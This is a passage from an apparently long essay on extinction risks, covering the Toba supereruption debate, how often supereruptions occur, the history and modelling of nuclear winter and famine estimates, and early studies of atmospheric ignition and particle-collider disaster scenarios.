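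Ambrose accepted that a six-year winter, much shorter than a generation, might have caused a dramatic crash in numbers but "could not itself have greatly affected the genetic structure of human populations". His case therefore required a longer period of hardship, lasting 11,500 years or about 550 generations. This period included the six-year winter, about a thousand years of extreme cold that he believed the winter had started, and a glacial phase that lasted until 59,500 years ago.

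The argument now depended on whether Toba had caused the thousand years of cold. Greenland ice does record a cold spell at about the time of the eruption. Gathorne-Hardy and Harcourt-Smith thought it was no colder than others shortly before and after it, which had occurred without a supereruption. Ambrose answered that they had relied on graphs averaged over about 400 years, and that finer data showed this spell was the longest in the record and cold throughout. He may be right, but an unusually long cold spell could have had another cause. McGraw and colleagues note that in later simulations Toba's effects on the climate ended within a few decades. If Toba did not cause the thousand years of cold, the eruption could still have killed many people, but it would not explain the genetic evidence that prompted the hypothesis.

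### Looking on either side of the ash

Toba's ash fell at almost the same time everywhere it landed, so it marks a single date in lake mud and archaeological sites thousands of kilometres apart. Researchers can compare what lies just below the ash with what lies just above it.

Lane and colleagues studied sediment from Lake Malawi in East Africa in 2013, and Yost and colleagues followed in 2018. Both teams found little change after the eruption. This sets a rough limit on the local cooling, because a drop of more than about 4 °C should have killed off some of the lake's organisms. Yost's team called the catastrophe hypothesis "falsified", in a passage that Hawks quotes in *The so-called Toba bottleneck simply didn't happen*. Hawks was already involved in the dispute as lead author of the study that dated the bottleneck to two million years ago.

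Archaeologists have applied the same test to people. Excavations in India and South Africa show that people lived at the sites both before and after the eruption, and in southern Africa a lasting advance in technology came after it. These finds are hard to reconcile with a disaster that emptied most of the inhabited world. They are weaker evidence against a smaller disaster, because a site with stone tools above and below the ash could still have been empty for a few years or had fewer people, and a handful of sites may not be typical.

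Black and colleagues suggested in 2021 that the places studied so far had been sheltered from the worst of a severe worldwide cooling. But when McGraw and colleagues simulated the eruption, the sites in India and Malawi usually cooled at least as much as the world average. Because the two models place the worst cooling in different regions, neither can settle how well the sites represent the rest of the planet. A moderate fall in population remains possible, but the sites provide no evidence that humanity nearly died out.

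### The size of the droplets

Toba's eruption cooled the world by 2 to 4 °C in some climate models and by more than 8 °C in others, even with similar amounts of sulphur. McGraw and colleagues traced most of this difference to sulphate droplet size, which left no record in the ice.

The droplets have two opposite effects. They reflect sunlight, which cools the surface, and they absorb heat rising from the Earth, which warms it. Large droplets are poor reflectors for their mass but absorb heat almost as well as small ones. At a radius of about 2 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) the two effects cancel. A bigger eruption also tends to make bigger droplets, because they collide and merge and because more sulphur condenses on those already there. McGraw and colleagues described this growth by comparison with Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines that released about 18 million tonnes of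 sulphur dioxide in 1991:

r = 0.55 × (S / 18)ᵏ

Here r is the peak average droplet radius in micrometres, and S is the mass of sulphur dioxide in millions of tonnes. The exponent k lies between 0, if all the extra sulphur forms new droplets of the same size, and 1/3, if the number of droplets stays the same and the extra sulphur makes them larger. The limit is 1/3 because a droplet's volume grows as the cube of its radius. For an eruption releasing 2,000 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, a figure often used for Toba, the radius could be between 0.55 and 2.64 micrometres. Across that range, the model gave results from about 11 °C of cooling to about 2 °C of warming.

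They then took the sulphur mass and droplet size from each earlier study and looked up the corresponding cooling in their own results. It was close to the cooling each earlier study had found. They could not reproduce the earlier findings using the sulphur mass alone.

To narrow the range for Toba, they turned to Samalas, an Indonesian volcano that released about 120 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1257. Tree rings suggest that summers on northern land then cooled by about 1 °C, and their model produced that cooling only with droplets of 0.86 to 1.22 micrometres. When they extended the curve from Pinatubo through Samalas to larger eruptions, their best estimate was that no tropical eruption could cool the world by more than 1 °C, however much sulphur it released. They allowed that the maximum could be about 1.5 °C, and thought cooling of more than 5 °C highly unlikely.

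That is a long extrapolation, since Toba may have released some seventeen times as much sulphur as Samalas. The simulations also did not account for large droplets falling faster. If the largest droplets fell out of the stratosphere quickly, the average droplet would stay smaller and reflect more sunlight, so the true cooling could be greater than the best estimate. Younger reports for NASA that Luis Millán, an atmospheric scientist at the agency who was not involved in the work, called for a full comparison of models and more laboratory studies.

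The estimate also relies on tree rings being accurate. McGraw and Polvani (2025), in *Do Climate Models Support Claims of Volcanic Global Catastrophes?*, examined the three largest eruptions of the last thousand years and found that models generally produced more cooling than the rings indicate. One model cooled northern summers by more than 5 °C after Samalas. When McGraw and Polvani chose droplet sizes that made the simulated cooling match the rings, rainfall stayed close to normal almost everywhere. Some specialists suspect that the tree rings are wrong, not the models, because growth in one year depends partly on earlier years and may not reflect the most extreme cold. If the rings understate the cooling after Samalas, the estimate for Toba is too low as well.

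### How often supereruptions happen

Estimates of how often supereruptions happen rose while estimates of their effects shrank. An early figure by the volcanologist Robert Decker became popular in writing on existential risk, but Beard and colleagues report that volcanologists often regarded it as pessimistic. Mason and colleagues calculated in 2004 that a supereruption happens once every 45,000 to 714,000 years. They used 42 eruptions from the past 36 million years, but erosion and burial could have hidden many others over that time.

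Rougier and colleagues estimated how often supereruptions occur, using a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. They found that many of the recorded magnitudes were suspiciously round numbers. The database also listed fewer small eruptions further back in time, almost certainly because their traces had disappeared. The team therefore counted smaller eruptions only over the recent period in which the record seemed complete, mostly the last 2,000 years, but used the full 100,000 years for the largest. They then fitted a smooth curve to the relation between size and frequency, which gave one eruption of magnitude 8 or more every 17,000 years, with a 95 per cent interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years.

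If such eruptions occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the next century is

P = 1 − e^(−100/17,000) ≈ 0.006

or about 1 in 170. The ends of the interval correspond to about 1 in 50 and 1 in 480. The curve predicts about three times as many eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 as the four in the database, and the team inferred that around eight are still undiscovered. If some of those never happened, supereruptions are rarer than the central estimate.

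The study's table of results stops at magnitude 8, and Toba released more than ten times as much material as an eruption of that magnitude. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the same study for an estimate that eruptions of Toba's size are between 60,000 and 6 million years apart. This hundredfold range is unsurprising, since only one such eruption has occurred in the past 100,000 years.

A higher frequency makes supereruptions a more pressing danger to civilisation, as Rougier and colleagues emphasise, but it also suggests that each one is less deadly to the species, because humans have survived more of them. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so at one every 17,000 years it has lived through about seventeen, most recently at Taupo in New Zealand some 25,400 years ago.

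### Why a single eruption is an unlikely cause of extinction

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that volcanologists remain sceptical that one eruption could kill everybody. The hot flows and heaviest ash destroy life within a few hundred kilometres, while the worldwide harm comes from sulphate, which is mostly gone within a few years. A modern supereruption could still cause a terrible famine, because billions of people now depend on farming and long-distance trade, which nobody did in Toba's time. But humanity would survive if some people lasted until harvests recovered, and people survived Toba 74,000 years ago with stone tools and no stored grain.

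Flood basalts have a much worse record of extinctions than supereruptions. In these eruptions, lava pours intermittently from long cracks in the ground for hundreds of thousands of years. Sulphate disappears soon after each outburst, but carbon dioxide can accumulate, warming the climate and making the sea more acidic. Five mass extinctions in the past 500 million years each removed more than three-quarters of all species. Researchers believe flood basalts played a significant part in three of them, at the ends of the Permian, Triassic and Cretaceous periods, although an asteroid impact is the leading explanation for the Cretaceous extinction.

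Flood basalts occur roughly once every 20 to 30 million years, at irregular intervals. At that rate there would have been about 17 to 25 in 500 million years, so most did not coincide with one of the five great extinctions. The chance that one will begin in the next century is about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 300,000. If one did begin, people would have thousands of generations in which to move, change their crops or find other ways to live.

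## Nuclear winter, a mechanism known only from calculation

Nobody has observed a nuclear winter, the months or years of cold and darkness that smoke from burning cities could bring, though writers often call it a discovery. The atomic bombs of August 1945 burned two cities and had no noticeable effect on the world's climate. Researchers have had to calculate what a larger war would do, and they can test only some of the steps in the calculation, using forest fires, volcanoes and laboratory experiments.

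### The overlooked smoke

In the 1950s and early 1960s, nuclear strategists debated whether blast or fire would do most of the damage in a war. They settled on blast because every explosion was certain to produce it, and they treated fire as a secondary effect, according to the National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to a 1985 study. Scientists considering more distant effects concentrated on fallout. American researchers evaluated it from 1949 to 1959 in Projects Gabriel and Sunshine, and in 1954 the Castle Bravo test exposed people on Rongelap Atoll, more than 150 kilometres away, to serious doses of radiation.

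A few people did consider the climate. In 1956 the US Weather Bureau thought it conceivable that dust from a war could start a new ice age, but it did not publicise the study (American Institute of Physics, *Wintry Doom*, 2022). In 1965 Robert Ayres analysed blast, fire and fallout together and noted that the environmental effects could be very severe, but he lacked the data to make a convincing case.

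In 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the long-term effects of a 10,000-megaton nuclear war (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). Two years earlier, Foley and Ruderman had pointed out that nuclear fireballs produce nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone. The panel spent much of its effort on this problem and concluded that a war might remove about half of the world's ozone. It expected dust to cause no more than the slight cooling that followed the eruption of Krakatoa in 1883, but conceded that it could not rule out something more dramatic.

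Later work has supported the panel's estimate for dust. In their 1985 review, *Nuclear winter*, Levi and Rothman still expected the dust from a large war to cool the northern hemisphere by only about 1 °C over a year. The panel went wrong by paying too little attention to smoke. Paul Ehrlich and colleagues objected in 1977 that firestorms might pollute the air badly enough to "force Homo sapiens into extinction". They were right to focus on smoke, but nobody calculated how much sunlight it would block until 1982, so theirs was a possibility argument.

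### Smoke in Brazil and dust on Mars

Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, had collected smoke samples in Brazil to find out how much carbon dioxide came from burning forests. When he began studying nuclear war in 1981 for the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, he saw that the 1975 panel had not fully accounted for smoke. He and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest. They suggested that cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke. They did not calculate temperatures or say whether the surface would cool or warm.

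Other researchers came to the problem by studying Mars. When the Mariner 9 spacecraft reached the planet in late 1971, a dust storm covered all of it. The dust absorbed sunlight and warmed the air around it, while the ground below became much colder than usual. Months later the dust settled, the upper air cooled and the ground warmed again. Sagan (1983) recalled in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the magazine *Parade*, that he, James Pollack and Brian Toon then applied what they had learned to volcanic eruptions on Earth. They calculated a cooling of a fraction of a degree in most cases, which agreed well with measurements. Their method had therefore passed tests for Martian dust and for volcanic particles on Earth, but not for soot.

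The Alvarez hypothesis also contributed to the discovery. Toon and his colleagues were modelling the dust cloud from an asteroid impact when William Moran, of the National Research Council in Washington, noticed that nuclear explosions would also throw up dust. He started discussions in March 1981, and a panel met that December and again in April 1982. At the second meeting Richard Turco, who had studied nuclear weapons for years, presented calculations of nuclear dust based partly on the asteroid work. He and Eric Jones also told the panel what Crutzen and Birks had found about smoke, and the panel immediately saw that the finding was important. Turco, Toon, Thomas Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan then calculated the effects of smoke and dust together. Sagan wrote that scientists had uncovered the danger "more or less by accident".

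### From warheads to smoke

The five published their results in *Science* as Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), *Nuclear winter*. They modelled several dozen wars. In the main one, the Soviet Union, the United States and their allies exploded 5,000 megatons, of which 1,000 fell on cities and industry and 4,000 on military targets. The mass of smoke is a product of four quantities:

S = A × F × e × w

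A is the area burned, F is the mass of fuel that burns on each unit of area, e is the fraction of that fuel that becomes fine smoke, and w is the fraction of the smoke that rain does not wash out immediately. Levi and Rothman set out the values that the group used:

| | Forests | City centres | Outer cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 5 | 100 | 15 |
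| Fraction that becomes fine smoke | 0.032 | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Fraction left after rain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Smoke (million tonnes) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

For example, the outer cities contribute 3.4 billion tonnes of burnt fuel, of which 4.5 per cent, or 154 million tonnes, becomes fine smoke. Rain removes a quarter of that, leaving 115 million tonnes. The three columns add up to 210 million tonnes, and adding smouldering fires brought the group's total to 225 million. Cities received only a fifth of the explosive power but supplied about 60 per cent of the smoke, because they hold much more fuel than forests do.

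None of the four quantities was well known. To burn 240,000 square kilometres of city, the two sides would have had to set fire to almost every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. Levi and Rothman thought this very improbable, because many warheads would fall on the same places (planners may have aimed 60 at Moscow alone). They thought the area could be a quarter as large. One detailed study estimated that no more than 70,000 square kilometres of forest would burn, instead of 500,000. Estimates of the fraction of fuel that becomes smoke came from laboratory fires and forestry burns, such as a 1,600-acre burn in Ontario in August 1985.

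When Levi and Rothman combined the plausible ranges for all the quantities, they got between 4 and 318 million tonnes of smoke. The Academy's 1985 study used a baseline of 180 million tonnes, with a range of 20 to 650 million. At the low end of either range, there might be no nuclear winter.

### From smoke to cold

Once the smoke has spread over the northern hemisphere, its effect on sunlight follows from its optical depth, a measure of how much the smoke dims the light:

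τ = k × S / H

Here k is the area over which each gram of smoke absorbs light, about 2 square metres, and H is the area of the hemisphere, about 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres. With 210 million tonnes of smoke, τ is about 1.6. The fraction of light that passes straight down through the smoke is e^(−τ), or about 20 per cent. When the Sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light crosses twice as much smoke, and only about 4 per cent gets through. This estimate leaves out the light that the smoke scatters. In the group's full calculation, daylight on the ground fell to a few per cent of normal, too little for plants to live by photosynthesis.

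Smoke absorbs visible light much more strongly than the infrared radiation by which the ground loses heat, so the ground keeps cooling while little sunlight arrives to warm it. In the group's main case, temperatures inland fell to about −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months, even after a summer war. With dust but no smoke, temperatures fell by at most 7 °C. Dust made the cold last longer because the fireballs carried some of the dust directly into the stratosphere, while most of the smoke started lower down.

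The model was very simple. It represented the atmosphere as a single column of air above an all-land planet with no winds or seasons, and it assumed that smoke was spread evenly from the start. The group estimated that the warmth of the oceans would reduce the temperature drop by about 30 per cent in the middle of continents and 70 per cent near coasts.

They also modelled a war of only 100 megatons, all of it over cities, and found nearly as much cooling as in the main case. Sagan concluded that the threshold for nuclear winter was very low. Levi and Rothman pointed out that this war would burn the centres of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people. For this case the group also doubled the assumed amount of fuel in city centres and the share of each city that counted as its centre, and more than doubled the fraction of smoke that escaped into the air. These changes produced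 nearly ten times as much smoke as the main case's assumptions would have. The comparison does show that megatons are a poor guide to the danger, since the climate responds to the smoke, but it is much weaker evidence that any 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter.

### Milder models and burning oil wells

Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov in Moscow were the first to use a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere, also in 1983. Their model included oceans and 150 million tonnes of smoke, and land temperatures still fell far below freezing. Other three-dimensional models generally gave smaller drops than the single-column model had. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the outcome would be closer to a "nuclear fall" (autumn). In their model the oceans supplied heat and rain removed much of the smoke. They thought the most apocalyptic conclusions of 1983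 now had a vanishingly small probability. The cooling they predicted would still have ruined harvests, because many crops fail after a few cold nights in the growing season, so famine was likely whether or not the survivors froze.

By 1990, Turco, Toon and colleagues had revised most of their inputs. In *Climate and Smoke*, they cut their estimates of some fuels, such as construction timber, to between a third and a half of the earliest figures. But they now expected burning fuel to produce five or six times as much soot, the black part of smoke that absorbs most of the light, and rain to remove only 10 to 25 per cent of it immediately, instead of 25 to 50 per cent. These changes largely cancelled out. The group expected land in the northern mid-latitudes to cool by an average of 10 to 20 °C in midsummer, compared with 10 to 25 °C in the original estimate for land as a whole.

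Turco and colleagues took this as confirmation of the theory. The physics had held up, and the new inputs were better supported by evidence. But the close match with the 1983 results was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions had offset each other.

In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming in much of South Asia. The smoke made it dark at noon near the fires and cooled the land around the Persian Gulf by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests were not disrupted. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), Sagan listed this forecast among his mistakes. The fires disproved the idea that any large mass of black smoke would climb into the stratosphere. They were a weaker test of what a burning city would do, because the wells were scattered across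 a desert and each sent up its own plume.

Forest fires have since given better evidence that smoke can rise by absorbing sunlight. In 2017 the heat of fires in western Canada carried smoke into the lower stratosphere. Pengfei Yu and colleagues reported in 2019 that the smoke then absorbed sunlight and rose from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. Modellers had predicted this effect in the 1980s. One simulation from that time began with 170 million tonnes of smoke only 2 to 5 kilometres up in July. After 20 days, ten times as much smoke remained as when the smoke did not absorb sunlight. The Canadian fires confirmed the process, but at a tiny fraction of the scale of a nuclear war.

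### The dispute over a smaller war

Research on nuclear winter almost stopped when the Cold War ended. In 2007 Toon and Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, returned to the subject by modelling a war between India and Pakistan. They assumed that 100 bombs of the size used on Hiroshima would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The model produced a global cooling of more than 1 °C that lasted for over a decade (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023, *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*).

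This was the first model of the problem to combine a full ocean with an atmosphere tall enough for the soot to keep rising. The mass of soot aloft fell by a factor of e, about 2.7, every seven years, so the fraction left after t years was

e^(−t/7)

By that formula, about half the soot would remain after five years. If volcanic sulphate falls by the same factor every year, less than 1 per cent would remain by then. A modest amount of soot could therefore affect many harvests in a row. Robock and Toon also modelled 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia, and found that summer temperatures would fall below freezing across much of the northern hemisphere.

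Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged the regional result in 2018. They simulated the fires instead of assuming how high the soot would rise, and found that most of it stayed low enough for rain to remove. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) compares this study with one from 2014 by Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and a colleague, which found cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C after five years. Both groups simulated the same war with the same climate model, so they disagreed about how high the soot would rise in its first hours, not about how the climate responds to it.

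Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that Reisner's team had modelled the wrong kind of fire. They argued that the crowded cities of India and Pakistan contain more fuel per square kilometre, enough to start a firestorm, in which winds blow inwards and a single hot column carries the smoke upwards. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory then simulated the fires and the climate themselves. They found that the smoke rose higher and cooled the climate more than in the Los Alamos simulations, but that the cooling ended sooner than Mills and colleagues had calculated. Robock and colleagues cite this result as very similar to their own. Scouras and colleagues consider it intermediate and the question unresolved, which seems the fairer reading, because a cooling that ends sooner ruins fewer harvests.

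In 2026, Ananth Ranjithkumar and colleagues modelled the same war on the border between Ukraine and Russia, again starting with 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, according to Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*. In the model, the northern hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, Russia by up to 5 °C and the United States by up to 4 °C, and the climate took about six years to recover. The news site Rambler, in *Ученые оценили климатические последствия ядерной войны на границе РФ и Украины*, points out that the team took the soot figure from the India–Pakistan studies without working out how much fuel eastern Europe contains. The study is evidence of how the effects of a given amount of soot depend on where it starts, but it does not help resolve the dispute with Los Alamos.

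Ranjithkumar and colleagues also modelled the fallout and found that about 40 per cent of the long-lived radioactive material came down in the southern hemisphere. Piacente describes this as a grave threat to public health, but Rambler gives the highest accumulated dose in distant countries as 0.9 millisieverts, well below what people receive from natural sources. In this scenario, dangerous exposure occurred only in the war zone during the first two days.

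### From cold to famine

Even a small cooling can matter to farmers because it shortens the frost-free season. Jonas Jägermeyr, Robock and colleagues used several crop models to simulate the effects of 5 million tonnes of soot. They found that world production of maize, wheat, rice and soya fell by about 12 per cent in a single year, four times the largest drop on record. Stored food and trade could make up most of the loss at first. By the fifth year of the simulation, the maize and wheat available had fallen by more than 20 per cent in 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion.

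In 2022 Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues extended the method to larger wars and calculated how many people the remaining food could support. They added up the calories from crops, livestock and fish in each country in the second year after the war and divided them by what a person needs to survive, an average of 1,911 kilocalories a day. With 37 million tonnes of soot, between 1 and 2 billion people would starve. With 150 million tonnes, more than 5 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied would starve. The United States, Russia and China would each lose over 90 per cent of their people.

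To count the deaths, Xia and colleagues assumed that people would use up stored food within months and that all international trade in food would stop. Farmers would keep half their livestock, and people would eat half of the crops that had gone to feed animals. Within each country, food would go to as many people as it could keep alive, each receiving exactly enough, and everyone else would receive nothing. This last assumption keeps the number of deaths as low as the food allows, since real people would not share so efficiently, and those without food might attack those who had it. Assuming that trade stops raises the number, because exporters such as Argentina and Australia would have food to spare.

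Xia and colleagues also left out damage to crops from ultraviolet light, shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and the collapse of governments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange might cause water, power and financial systems to fail in countries far from the fighting. The figure of five billion deaths is therefore best read as the result of assuming that a war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere and that food is shared according to certain rules. Someone who doubts the assumption about soot has no reason to accept the figure as a forecast.

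### The National Academies look at the whole chain

The US Congress asked for a new review of the subject, which a National Academies committee published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee thought that earlier studies had often used wars far larger than present arsenals would allow. There were more than 50,000 nuclear weapons in 1983, when Sagan was writing, but just over 12,000 by 2023, about 4,000 of them deployed. The committee proposed four wars for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 nuclear explosions, and assumed that countries would use about half of their weapons and keep the rest in reserve.

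The review ran no models of its own and did not calculate the effects of any of the four war scenarios on the climate. It also left out fallout, under its instructions from Congress. It is therefore a mistake to cite the review as proof that nuclear winter would or would not happen.

The committee ranked the steps by how well scientists understand them. It considered the climate's response to a known amount of soot relatively well understood. Scientists know much less about which targets the two sides would hit, how modern cities would burn, and what hungry societies would do. Historical city fires may be a poor guide, since buildings now contain different materials. Blast can put out flames, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts new fires. Another major uncertainty is how much soot the rain would remove.

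These uncertainties compound. Suppose that each of the four quantities in the smoke formula could be twice or half its best estimate. If all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, the calculated mass of smoke would be 16 times too high or too low. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error would be a factor of about four. Even that smaller error could mean 37 million tonnes of smoke instead of 150 million, which in Xia's calculation would reduce the deaths from more than 5 billion to between 1 and 2 billion.

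To narrow the range, the National Academies committee recommended that different groups run their models with the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. Such comparisons can show whether results differ because of how the models treat fires or how they treat the atmosphere. The mass of soot also depends heavily on whether a government would aim at cities, which model comparisons cannot determine.

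### Why a vast famine may not mean extinction

In 1983, scientists relying on the same climate calculation made claims of different strength about extinction. Turco, Toon and colleagues wrote that the cold, darkness and radioactivity could be "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species". In a companion paper on the biological effects, Ehrlich, Sagan and colleagues wrote that the human population might fall to prehistoric levels or below, and that they could not exclude human extinction. In *Parade* magazine, Sagan called extinction "a real possibility".

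Ehrlich and colleagues made the most defensible statement about extinction, but, like the objection of 1977, it was only an argument about what was possible. They took the risk seriously partly because the smoke might cross the equator. Earlier writers had assumed that people in the southern hemisphere would be fairly safe. In the new calculations, however, the heated smoke spread southwards, as dust does in storms on Mars.

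In later models, the smoke still spreads south, but the cooling there is milder. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand have large oceans around them, which lose heat slowly, and they normally export a lot of food. In Xia's calculation, they could still feed their present populations after the worst of the wars. If 5 billion of 6.7 billion people died, about 1.7 billion would remain, roughly as many as were alive in 1900. This would be by far the worst disaster in human history, but humans would go extinct only if the survivors died as well.

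Robock and colleagues describe several things that could each kill many of them. The food figures cover only the second year, and harvests would stay poor for several more. Fleets of hungry refugees would sail south. Supplies of fertiliser, fuel, medicines and spare parts would probably stop. Nobody has modelled these effects together. But to cause extinction they would have to kill everyone, including people on remote islands with fish and farmland. People in all three countries also farmed before they had tractors or synthetic fertiliser.

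Some recent statements still come close to the claims of 1983. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Toon at Stanford University, states that environmental change and social breakdown could cause a number of deaths "approaching the population of the planet". It compares the effects to those of the Chicxulub impact, which it describes as more extreme. Levi and Rothman calculated that the asteroid released about ten thousand times as much energy as a 5,000-megaton war would, although energy is only a rough guide to how much material would block the Sun. If Salotti is right that some people would survive even a repeat of that impact, some should also survive a nuclear winter.

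One of Sagan's arguments that nuclear war could cause human extinction did not depend on the temperature figures. Scientists had underestimated fallout, failed to foresee the damage to ozone and overlooked smoke for almost forty years, so he thought it likely that they were still missing harmful effects. This record is a good reason to doubt that the list of dangers is complete. But it does not establish that a missing effect would be deadly enough to kill the last survivors, and Sagan acknowledged that he and his colleagues might have left out something that would make the effects milder.

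## Atmospheric ignition and accelerator accidents, raised and rejected by theory

Everyone would die if the atmosphere caught fire or an experiment destroyed the Earth. It is much harder to establish that an asteroid, a volcano or nuclear winter would kill everyone. The doubt about atmospheric ignition and accelerator accidents is whether they can happen at all. Physicists raised these dangers from theory and then rejected them, partly by calculation and partly by looking at what has survived in space.

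### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, while the United States was planning the first atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the bomb's heat might make nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the fusing air might heat the air around it until that fused too, and the reaction could spread across the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus, and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

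Bethe estimated that the first bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so physicists could not call ignition impossible, according to Physics Today. The test went ahead in July 1945. In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a fuller analysis, which stayed secret until 1973.

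They compared two rates. Nitrogen worried them most, because it makes up most of the air and its nuclei release far more energy than oxygen nuclei do when they fuse. Nuclei repel each other electrically, so they fuse readily only when they collide at enormous speed, which requires extremely hot air. But hot air also contains loose electrons, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. The three physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor:

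safety factor = energy radiated per second / energy released by fusion per second

The reaction can sustain itself only if the safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, is below 1. To be cautious, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" overestimated the gains by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), as much as the most energetic of the common reactions. Even so, the losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The safety factor was very large in moderately hot air but fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees.

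No bomb could heat the air to the temperature at which the margin is only 1.6. Bethe (1946), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimated that the air around an atomic bomb reaches roughly a million degrees, about a hundred-thousandth of that temperature. The heated region would also need a radius of about 57 metres, or the fast fragments from each fusion would escape before passing on their energy. Konopinski and his colleagues calculated that heating that much air would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of material, even if all the energy went into the air. The first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. A larger fireball would also lose energy faster, because escaping radiation would collide with more hot electrons and carry off some of their energy.

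The report's summary concluded that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The three physicists were more cautious in the final paragraphs, where they wrote that air might conceivably burn in some less simple way than the calculation allowed for, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through shock and radioactivity. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

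Bethe's article, published five months before the secret report, had already given the public a different argument, drawn from the stars. Even at the centre of an ordinary star, at about 20 million degrees, the reaction between protons and carbon would take several million years to use up the carbon. Stars contain all the elements that are abundant in air and water. If any of those elements reacted quickly at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. A star can sustain a slow reaction because its heat escapes slowly, while a bomb heats a small volume that cools almost at once. Bethe admitted that astronomers knew the temperatures inside stars only from theory, so he treated this argument as supplementary. He also wanted physicists to repeat the analysis before testing any improved bomb.

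In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calculated what it would take to ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. They ruled out a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere. For the oceans to ignite, they would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to start the reaction. Physicists can therefore answer the question much more firmly than they could in 1945.

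### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

A particle collider smashes beams of particles together at close to the speed of light, which concentrates energy in a tiny volume. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei. Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that some people feared it would create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in a letter that this was not credible, but added that strangelets were "a speculative but quite respectable possibility". He called a strangelet disaster implausible, but his letter, which was meant to calm fears about black holes, started a new fear about strangelets.

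Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (2000) examined three possible accidents.

- Strangelets: ordinary nuclei consist of two light kinds of quark, called up and down. In 1984 Edward Witten suggested that matter with many of the heavier "strange" quarks might be more stable. Ordinary nuclei would not turn into it by themselves, because many quarks would have to change at once. But a small lump of it, a strangelet, might absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole Earth.
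- Vacuum decay: empty space can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. If ours is not the state of lowest energy, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of a lower one. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- Microscopic black holes: a black hole forms when matter is squeezed so tightly that not even light can escape. One made in a collider would be far smaller than an atom, but if it were stable and stayed inside the Earth, it might swallow the planet.

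These arguments were about whether a disaster was possible, and some were weaker than others. For a strangelet to be dangerous, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the lump would have to be negatively charged, since a positive one would repel nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely. For example, surface effects should make small lumps unstable, and hot, violent collisions are a poor way to make them. The group was less willing to rely on theory to rule out vacuum decay, because physicists did not understand what happens at the highest energies well enough.

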